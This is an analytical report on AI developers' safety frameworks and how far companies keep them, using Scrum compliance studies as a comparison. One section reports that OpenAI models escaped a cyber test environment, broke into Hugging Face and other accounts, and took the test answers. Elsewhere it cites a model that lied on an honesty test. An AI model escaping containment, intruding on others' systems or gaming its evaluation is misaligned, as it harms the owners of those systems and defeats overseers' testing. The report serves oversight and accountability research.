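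- *Disputed reading*: the company and its critics disagree about what the framework requires. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.
- *Rewrite*: the company changes the framework in a way that weakens, narrows or removes a commitment. With version 3.0 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, according to Stelling and colleagues.

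The classes don't measure harm. Anthropic disclosed the late tests itself, and wrote that the extra days produced better tests and that the delay posed minimal risk. The company was judging its own case, but three days is a small overrun. Leaving a commitment out of a framework could matter far more, even though the developer hasn't broken any promise.

One event can also belong to two classes. After the late tests, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six. The same tests would have been well before the new deadline, so a reader can find the breach only by comparing them with the old policy.

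Compliance is hardest to judge when people disagree about what a rule means. OpenAI said that its safeguards for catching a model that deceives or works against its developers apply only if a model with high cyber ability can also act autonomously over long periods. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Because of that timing, the clarification is weak evidence of what the rule meant beforehand. The critics' confidence in their own reading doesn't settle the meaning either, and there is no independent body to rule on it before a release. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard.

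Gallagher sorts failures differently, into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. "Changing" matches a rewrite, and "ignoring" is close to a breach. But calling a failure "evading" presumes that the company knows what the rule means and is avoiding it, which is often the point in dispute.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 shows the difference between a disputed reading of a framework and a breach of it. The company's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released the model, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was built for coding. This makes the case a disputed reading, at least at first. If the framework contains no exception for coding models, the release was a breach, and anyone can check by reading the framework.

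### Matching the parts of Scrum to the parts of a framework

The Scrum studies checked teams element by element. Checking AI developers the same way requires matching each part of Scrum to a counterpart in the safety frameworks. The matching below is an analogy made for this comparison and does not come from the Scrum Guide or the frameworks.

| Part of Scrum | Nearest part of a safety framework | Where the match is loose |
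|---|---|---|
| Product Owner and Scrum Master | Responsible officers and review bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | A Product Owner decides what to build. Safety officers and review bodies decide, or advise on, whether to go ahead. |
| Estimates | Capability thresholds and the tests for them | A team learns within weeks whether it misjudged its own effort. A developer may not learn until after release that it misjudged a model. |
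| Quality assurance and the Definition of Done | Safeguards and the conditions for release | A team can repair a faulty item in the next Sprint. A developer cannot take back a model that someone has stolen. |
| Sprints and meetings | Test intervals and reports | Sprints have a fixed length. Developers may test because a new model is ready, whatever the date. |
| Product Backlog | The list of risks that a developer tracks | A team removes finished work from its list. A risk can last as long as people use the model. |

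The Definition of Done is the closest match, because it and a release condition both set a standard that work must meet before it leaves the people who made it. The match between estimation and capability testing is probably the loosest. A capability test measures something that already exists, and its result determines which protections the developer must have in place, whereas a Scrum estimate is a forecast that helps a team plan its next two weeks, and the team usually loses some time if it is wrong.

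### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed measurement of the frameworks' texts. They scored each of twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, so the study mainly measures which of those practices the frameworks leave out.

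Scores range from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention a practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher first scored three of the study's four dimensions, and another scored the fourth. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. Stelling and colleagues published a reason for every score, with quotations, so readers can check the basis for each one.

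The four dimensions are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (that is, reducing them through safeguards), and governance, meaning who decides and who oversees the decisions. Within a dimension, some criteria carry more weight than others, but the dimensions themselves count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identification, 21% for analysis and evaluation, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. Its overall score is the plain average:

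(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 137 ÷ 4 = 34.25, or about 34%.

That was the highest score of the twelve. OpenAI came next with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best available text on every criterion. Suppose two companies are graded on two equally important criteria. One scores 90% and 10%, and the other scores 10% and 90%. Each averages 50%, but a company that copied the better passage on each criterion would score 90%. For all twelve companies and all 65 criteria, this method gives 54%, three times the median company's score.

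The 54% figure is useful against the objection that the benchmark is too demanding, because a developer cannot easily dismiss a commitment as impractical if a competitor has already published it. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also selects scores that were too generous. And for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models can promise more, because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

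The study scores the text of each framework, not whether the company follows it, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic keeps a third of its promises. A company with careful staff and a thin document scores lower than one that has a good document but follows it poorly. The study also scores whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company could earn points for defining a capability threshold even if that threshold is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

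The choice of what to score can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a broader scorecard of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, but Google DeepMind scores higher when research and model cards also count. A one-point gap on the SaferAI scale means very little because the scorers had to make many close judgments about wording.

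The scores also age quickly. Anthropic's 34% belongs to version 2.2 of its policy, and the company has since rewritten the whole document.

### Evidence on conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. It examines whether sixteen AI companies kept an older set of promises, eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content.

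Wang and colleagues first broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, much as Homewood and colleagues recommend for safety frameworks. The commitment on protecting model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met it. Two researchers scored all 480 cases independently and agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest. The two had read the same promise or the same evidence differently in about a quarter of cases, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to vague wording.

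Companies satisfied an average of 53% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, 25 of the 30 (83.3%), and Apple the fewest, four (13.3%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%. The commitment concerned sound and images, and half of the companies made no models that produce them, but Wang and colleagues gave those companies the points anyway, which raised the average. The eight companies to which the commitment applied averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

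Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so a zero doesn't show that a company left its models unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and some of the eleven largely do not develop their own models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something useful about security.

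This evidence is only indirect for judging safety frameworks, because the White House commitments are a different set of promises. The data are also almost two years old. The study's scores can't be combined with SaferAI's, because the two sets measure different things on different scales. For example, Cohere's scores of 8% from Stelling and colleagues and 43% from Wang and colleagues don't mean that it behaves better than its framework would suggest.

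Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed anything. For example, all sixteen companies satisfied the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but companies selling a model would report this even without a promise.

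## Roles: who decides and who checks

In half of the German teams, the Scrum Master had other duties, sometimes as project lead. A project lead promises the customer a delivery date, and a Scrum Master should object if the team skips its Retrospective to meet that date. When one person has both jobs, the person who should object is the one who promised the date. AI developers can also give one person both safety and product roles.

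Readers can find out how much power a safety officer or committee has by reading what the framework requires if one objects to a release. A committee that only gives advice is a weaker check than one whose approval the company needs, and it is weaker still if the chief executive picks its members. It also matters whether anyone holds the post. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names its office-holders in its framework, so this evidence has to come from company statements, job advertisements and reports of departures. The reporting line matters too, because an officer whose boss is responsible for releasing models on time has less freedom to delay one.

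### What the twelve frameworks promise

Governance is the part of risk management where the typical company is furthest behind the best of what its peers have written. The table compares the median scores that Stelling and colleagues found with those of a hypothetical company that copied the best available text on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median company | Best text from any company | Gap in percentage points |
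|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can draw on precedents from other industries for governance, but may need methods that researchers are still developing to analyze AI risks. If they are right, companies have less excuse for a low score on governance than for one on risk analysis. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and an AI company can appoint them without waiting for new research.

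Companies describe the decision to release a model better than they describe the check on that decision. Ten of the twelve score 50% or more on go/no-go protocols, the rules for deciding whether a model goes ahead. But the median score is 0% for both a management committee on risk and an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk. Seven companies score 0% on internal audit, in which staff independent of a decision examine how the company made it. Even a score of 50% allows for important gaps, and Stelling and colleagues find it unclear at most companies who has the final say or a veto.

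Only Anthropic, which scores 75%, describes in detail a role close to an executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft score 25% each because they mention a related role without explaining it. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, also has a governance board for its framework. A board can't fully replace an officer, since it meets only occasionally and no single member answers for the result. It is also a check on the product teams only if its members don't run them. Anyone judging G42 therefore needs to know who sits on the board, who appoints them and whether an executive can overrule them.

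### Anthropic's officer and trustees

Anthropic's 75% was for version 2.2 of its policy, but the post of Responsible Scaling Officer still exists. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and proposes changes to the policy. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy and receives reports of possible violations by the company.

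The officer's most important decision concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. The company's experts write a draft, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

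The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report only when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by a "marginal risk" argument, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. This argument is convenient for any company that wants to release a model, so it makes sense to require approval from people outside management.

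On paper, the officer has more power than an adviser, because the company needs the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the two disagree. It also doesn't bar the officer from running a research or product team, so the officer could approve their own team's model under their own interpretation of the rules.

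The Trust gained powers on 29 April 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3.2. The trustees can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for the reviewers it selects. They also have a right to regular briefings.

Suppose Anthropic concludes in a Risk Report that a new model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's research, and the trustees doubt it. They can have outside experts examine the report, and Anthropic needs their consent to choose the reviewers. Anthropic would ask for the reviewers' comments within 30 days, but it hasn't promised to hold back the model until the comments arrive. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto.

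Employees are another check, since they may know of violations that the directors and trustees can't see. Anthropic lets them report violations anonymously or under their own name. Because a report may concern a decision that the officer approved, staff can also send it to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The company promises to investigate every report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board each quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate.

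In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. This is useful because many of the policy's terms need interpretation, and an employee who isn't sure whether someone has broken a rule may not want to accuse anyone.

Outsiders may never hear about a confirmed violation. If it involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify its board, but it only "may" tell the public. Fewer employees can now check the full evidence. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete Risk Report, but Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The concern about leaks is reasonable, but the change is still a small rewrite because it narrows a commitment.

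### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less formal power than Anthropic's officer. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, and the role is supposed to rotate.

If the group concludes from the reports on a new model that the safeguards are insufficient and recommends a delay, the chief executive can still accept the remaining risk and release the model. The leadership can even decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states this explicitly so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its advice.

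A company could argue that its leadership needs the right to act alone because somebody has to take responsibility for the decision and an advisory group could delay an urgent one. At OpenAI, emergencies explain only part of this right, because the company has a separate fast track for risks that develop quickly, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with the leadership.

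OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board is the strongest check in the framework because only it can overrule the chief executive. However, OpenAI doesn't require the leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model, so the directors may have to withdraw a product that customers already use, which is harder than refusing to release it.

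Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore discover that the leadership had overruled the group, even if the public never found out. Unlike Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's doesn't specify who receives complaints about the decision-makers or how often the board hears about complaints, though the Raising Concerns Policy may cover both.

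OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework assigns legal responsibility without adding anyone who must approve a release. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees risk for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on releases.

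OpenAI was already revising the Preparedness Framework in August, so anyone judging a later release should check whether the leadership can still decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

### Who held OpenAI's safety posts in 2026

The people and teams behind OpenAI's framework changed several times within a year, while the published decision rules stayed the same. In December 2025 the company was looking for a head of preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job was to lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework and its execution. In May 2026 OpenAI listed the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems among those who could propose changes to its governance framework.

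OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July after two years in the post. His departure followed a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams under one leader (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

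Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less leverage to delay a product. Both effects are plausible. A safety researcher who joins a project early can influence how the team trains the model, which a reviewer who arrives a week before launch can't do. But if that researcher later wants to stop the launch, the dispute goes to an executive who is also responsible for the research.

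Other safety staff left in the same period. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on alignment (making models act as people intend); and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, who left in July. A list of office-holders made in June would have been outdated by August. The departures alone don't prove that the checks became weaker, since OpenAI could replace these people with equally capable ones.

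In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, the head of safety.

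According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The two accounts differ over whether this arrangement is still a Preparedness team. Constantin originally warned that no single team now had a complete view. On paper, the Safety Advisory Group still has one, because it reviews the reports on every model that the framework covers. Whether it can do this well depends on the people who write those reports, who now work in several teams. The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention a head of preparedness, so it leaves open whether anyone still held that post.

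Some evidence suggests that the merged organisation could still slow the company down. In August, after the merger, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, and it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But these pauses came after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under unusual pressure to act, so they are weaker evidence of how the same managers would treat a safety objection unknown outside the company.

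David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson is only one former employee, but his complaint suggests that a company can fill every post in its framework and still give the people in them too little time.

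### How far the Scrum comparison holds

OpenAI's merger resembles the case of the Scrum Master who is also project lead, since one executive is now responsible for both progress and caution. But OpenAI kept a separate head of safety below that executive, whereas in the Scrum case one person holds both roles. An Anthropic officer who also ran a product team, which the company's policy permits, would be a closer match.

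Combining the jobs isn't necessarily harmful in either field. Two of the German companies were content to have a respected developer as Scrum Master, and a safety officer with a second job might also have the authority to stop a release. The best evidence of this authority would be a case in which the officer objected and the company changed its plans. Outsiders rarely see such cases because companies don't usually publish their internal disagreements.

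The comparison is weakest where roles seem to be missing, because the German interviews describe what teams did, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored only texts. A company can employ a risk officer without mentioning it. OpenAI, for example, has a head of safety but isn't among the four companies they credit with an executive risk officer or a related role. Google DeepMind has removed the names of its review councils from its framework, but the councils may still meet.

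A company can also do the reverse and describe a post but leave it empty. How serious this is depends on what the company promised. Anthropic has committed to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, so a long vacancy would be a breach. OpenAI only lists its head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to its governance framework. If that post were empty, OpenAI would not have broken a promise to fill it, but it would have one fewer person whose job was to make the Preparedness Framework work.

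## Estimation: capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A Scrum team learns at the end of every Sprint how accurate its estimate was. An AI developer has to estimate what a model could help a skilled attacker do, or what the model could do if it acted against instructions, and may wait months for any sign of whether the estimate was right.

The two fields also differ on who should make the estimate. In Scrum, the people who will do the work should estimate it because they know it best, and an estimate that someone else imposes is a departure. AI developers also know their own models best, but a developer that places its model below a threshold avoids having to add stronger safeguards, so an outside estimate would be more trustworthy. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

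### From a definition to a verdict

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer defines the threshold, tests the model, allows a margin for error and judges the result. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI defines High capability as giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond what people could get from the tools available in 2021.

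OpenAI can't ask novices to build a weapon, so it tests the model on related tasks instead. Experts write questions about each stage of such a project, and staff test how well the model works with relevant tools. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. Researchers call getting the most out of a model elicitation. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model can appear harmless in the results.

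The margin covers two kinds of error. Testers may miss some of what the model can do, and the model may improve before anyone tests it again. A developer can allow for both by setting its warning level below the threshold or by starting work on safeguards early. OpenAI promises to start that work once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but it doesn't specify how far below the threshold a score must be for the company to hold off.

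The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The group doesn't have to clear a model with a low score or find that one with a high score has crossed the threshold.

### How little the frameworks quantify

Stelling and colleagues hold companies to a more exact standard, which requires a company to first state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Suppose a developer accepts one chance in 100,000 per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people, or an expected 0.01 deaths per year. If its experts estimate that a model at a certain threshold would, without safeguards, raise that chance to one in 10,000 per year, the safeguards must prevent at least nine in ten of these attacks. These numbers would be rough, but outsiders could see how the threshold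 and safeguards relate to the accepted risk, and could dispute any of them.

None of the twelve companies comes close to this.

| What Stelling and colleagues looked for | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A risk tolerance, overall | All below 25%. Meta has 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. |
| Tolerance as probability times severity | None states it this way, and the highest score is 10%. |
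| Capability thresholds with numbers | Eight score 10% or less. |
| A fixed schedule for testing | Seven score 10% or less. Anthropic scores 100%. |
| Attention to outside changes that raise the risk, such as better-equipped attackers | Ten score 10% or less. Google DeepMind scores 50%. |
| An argument that thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk within the tolerance | None scores above 50%. |

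Most companies describe the outcomes they want to prevent, and a few put a number on the harm. xAI, for example, refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But to set a risk tolerance, a company also has to state what probability of that harm it will accept. Two companies could both promise to prevent an attack that kills a hundred people, while one accepts a 1% chance of it and the other a one-in-a-million chance.

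The thresholds are often just as loose. Many companies ask whether a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift", or extra help, without specifying how much is meaningful. Suppose that novices complete 20% of the steps in a harmless laboratory exercise without a model and 30% with one. A company could call this a 50% improvement or a gain of only ten percentage points, and its framework would not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold.

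OpenAI is more precise. Under its most precise threshold, a model reaches the Critical level for AI that improves AI if it causes an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since AI research will already have been running at five times its old speed for months by the time anyone can confirm it. As an alternative, OpenAI offers an early sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't quantify it.

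### Anthropic's missing margin

Anthropic's first policy, in force from September 2023, had a numerical margin, and the company's experience with it shows why such margins are hard to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. Most visibly, it had finished a round of tests three days late. In tests of how well a model works on its own, staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with others they considered better. The policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, and Anthropic hadn't made one.

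The other two shortfalls affected the estimates more directly. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a working answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it disclosed the gaps in its internal report.

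Anthropic's policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area of risk the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It wrote that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test and the developer sets the danger level at 50%. A sixfold increase in scale is about 2.6 doublings. If the score rises by 10 points per doubling, the larger model will score about 46%, which is below the danger level, but if it rises by 12 points, the larger model will score about 51%, which is above it. The developer therefore has to know the rate quite accurately, and the rate must also stay the same for a model that nobody has trained yet.

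A Scrum team with 100 hours in a Sprint might plan only 80 hours of work and keep the other 20 for illness, bugs and tasks that take longer than expected. If the planned work regularly takes 95 hours, the team will know after a few Sprints that the buffer is large enough. The buffer is also measured in hours, like the work it protects. Anthropic measured its margin in scale, but the danger depended on ability, and converting one into the other required a forecast that the company couldn't make reliably.

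Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. For the missing buffer, its reason was that abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about the next model, and Anthropic had just described such forecasts as rough.

In response, Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months in the policy version that took effect on 15 October 2024, and noted that it could not yet make confident predictions about the buffer. A longer interval can improve each test, but the model can also change more between tests, which makes the buffer more important. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around its Risk Reports.

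### The "zone of ambiguity"

By 2026 Anthropic had a broader problem than the missing buffer. In announcing the new policy, it wrote that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

Biology is its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly. A model that fails them is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, because it can't answer basic questions about a pathogen. But passing is only weak evidence of danger, since someone who can answer exam questions may still fail in a laboratory. Once a model passes, the company can't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high.

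A harder test could settle this, but when Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear result could apply to a model that few people still use.

Anthropic was unsure whether some of its models had crossed a threshold, so in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards for them anyway. This is a sensible approach because the company can protect people without first resolving the doubt. However, it works only while the company can implement the safeguards, and Anthropic says one company might be unable to achieve those for its next levels alone. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this is much less persuasive when it is unclear whether the model has crossed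 it.

A similar difficulty arose with the threshold for AI that does AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it, but added that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to write reports on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so an important precaution again depended less on an estimate the company didn't trust.

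The wording of that threshold was also ambiguous. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, from 2 April, specifies that Anthropic means the overall speed.

The two readings can give very different results. Suppose that half of progress comes from researchers' work and half from growing computing power. If AI makes the researchers twice as productive while computing power grows as before, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5). The model would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but be well short of it on the overall-progress reading. On these assumptions, Anthropic chose the reading under which a model crosses the threshold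 later. It described the change as a clarification that doesn't significantly alter the policy, and the drafters may well have meant that reading from the start. But for the five weeks before the clarification, an outsider could not have known from the original sentence alone which reading to apply.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test problems. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity on their side. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.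 It later added that the models had also entered four accounts on other services.

The models' cheating made the test an unreliable measure of their ability, but the break-in was evidence of what they could do. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks. That matters for judging its safeguards, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of the models' ability, because OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests on models that almost never refuse.

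Critics soon argued that the models had reached the Critical level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying the prototype looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of The Midas Project, also thought a plain reading supported this, but he saw room for dispute. One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the Hugging Face case may not have been severe enough. A model might also have to show that it can take deep control of a computer's operating system.

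Johnson's doubt applies to only one of the two routes to Critical. The critics have a stronger case on the other, a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI's models had a testing goal, chose the target themselves and completed the attack. The company wrote that the incident showed advanced models can find "novel attack paths in real-world systems". It is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target. OpenAI also attributes the attack to a combination of models, so outsiders can't tell which of them could have done it alone.

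OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold. It promised a technical report and said it would take the findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not yet given the prototype that label.

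The company's duties under the framework changed as the evidence about Astra grew.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found | What its framework required | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face. It announced no Critical finding. | A halt to further development if a model was Critical, until OpenAI had specified strong enough safeguards. No such halt if it was only High. | Deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks after the incident. |
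| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical for Astra. | Extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls. Added monitoring whenever Astra used tools. |
| 28 August | It had not yet announced a finding. | The same. | Restarted a large training run that it had put on hold. |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical. | The halt described above, and sufficient safeguards both during development and before release. | Judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later. |

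The Safety Advisory Group can make three findings, and "cannot rule out" is not one of them. The closest is a request for more research, and OpenAI did continue testing. It also acted before it was certain, much as Anthropic had done in biology. The rule on halting development doesn't expressly cover a model that may be Critical, so OpenAI arguably did more on 7 August than the rule required.

The restart on 28 August is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that it resumed the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The framework allowed the company to continue if these met a Critical standard, but it did not define that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then begun to rewrite the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the restart complied with it.

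The evidence for the designation itself was stronger than in July. Besides attacking a browser, Astra found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control. Johnson had suggested that the threshold might require this kind of control. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and its published examples concern browser software and one operating system. It still had to use judgment, and it chose the higher level.

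Much depended on when OpenAI reached a conclusion, though these three months don't show that it ignored its threshold. A Critical finding in July would have required a halt until the company had specified Critical-level safeguards. Without that finding, the company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

### Choice or immature measurement

Developers can reasonably blame some of this vagueness on the state of the science. Anthropic ran an expensive trial to resolve its doubts about biology, but the doubts remained, and its sixfold buffer required forecasts that it could not make. When Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' best combined text, risk analysis received the lowest score. If precise thresholds were easy to set, at least one of the twelve companies would probably have done better.

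xAI's framework is the best evidence on the other side. The draft included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests were above the draft's thresholds. xAI may have concluded that its numbers were poor measures of danger, which would be a good reason to replace them with better ones. It removed them instead, and the final text no longer contained limits that its own model had already exceeded. Whatever the motive, immature science can't explain why a company would be unable to write down numbers that it had published a few months before.

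Companies also respond to immature science in different ways. Cohere's framework excludes the risk that AI could act or copy itself autonomously, partly because studies of that risk are "limited in their methodological maturity". Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when the evidence on biological risk was inconclusive. The evidence may be weaker for one of these risks than for the other, but uncertainty about a risk is a poor reason to stop looking for it.

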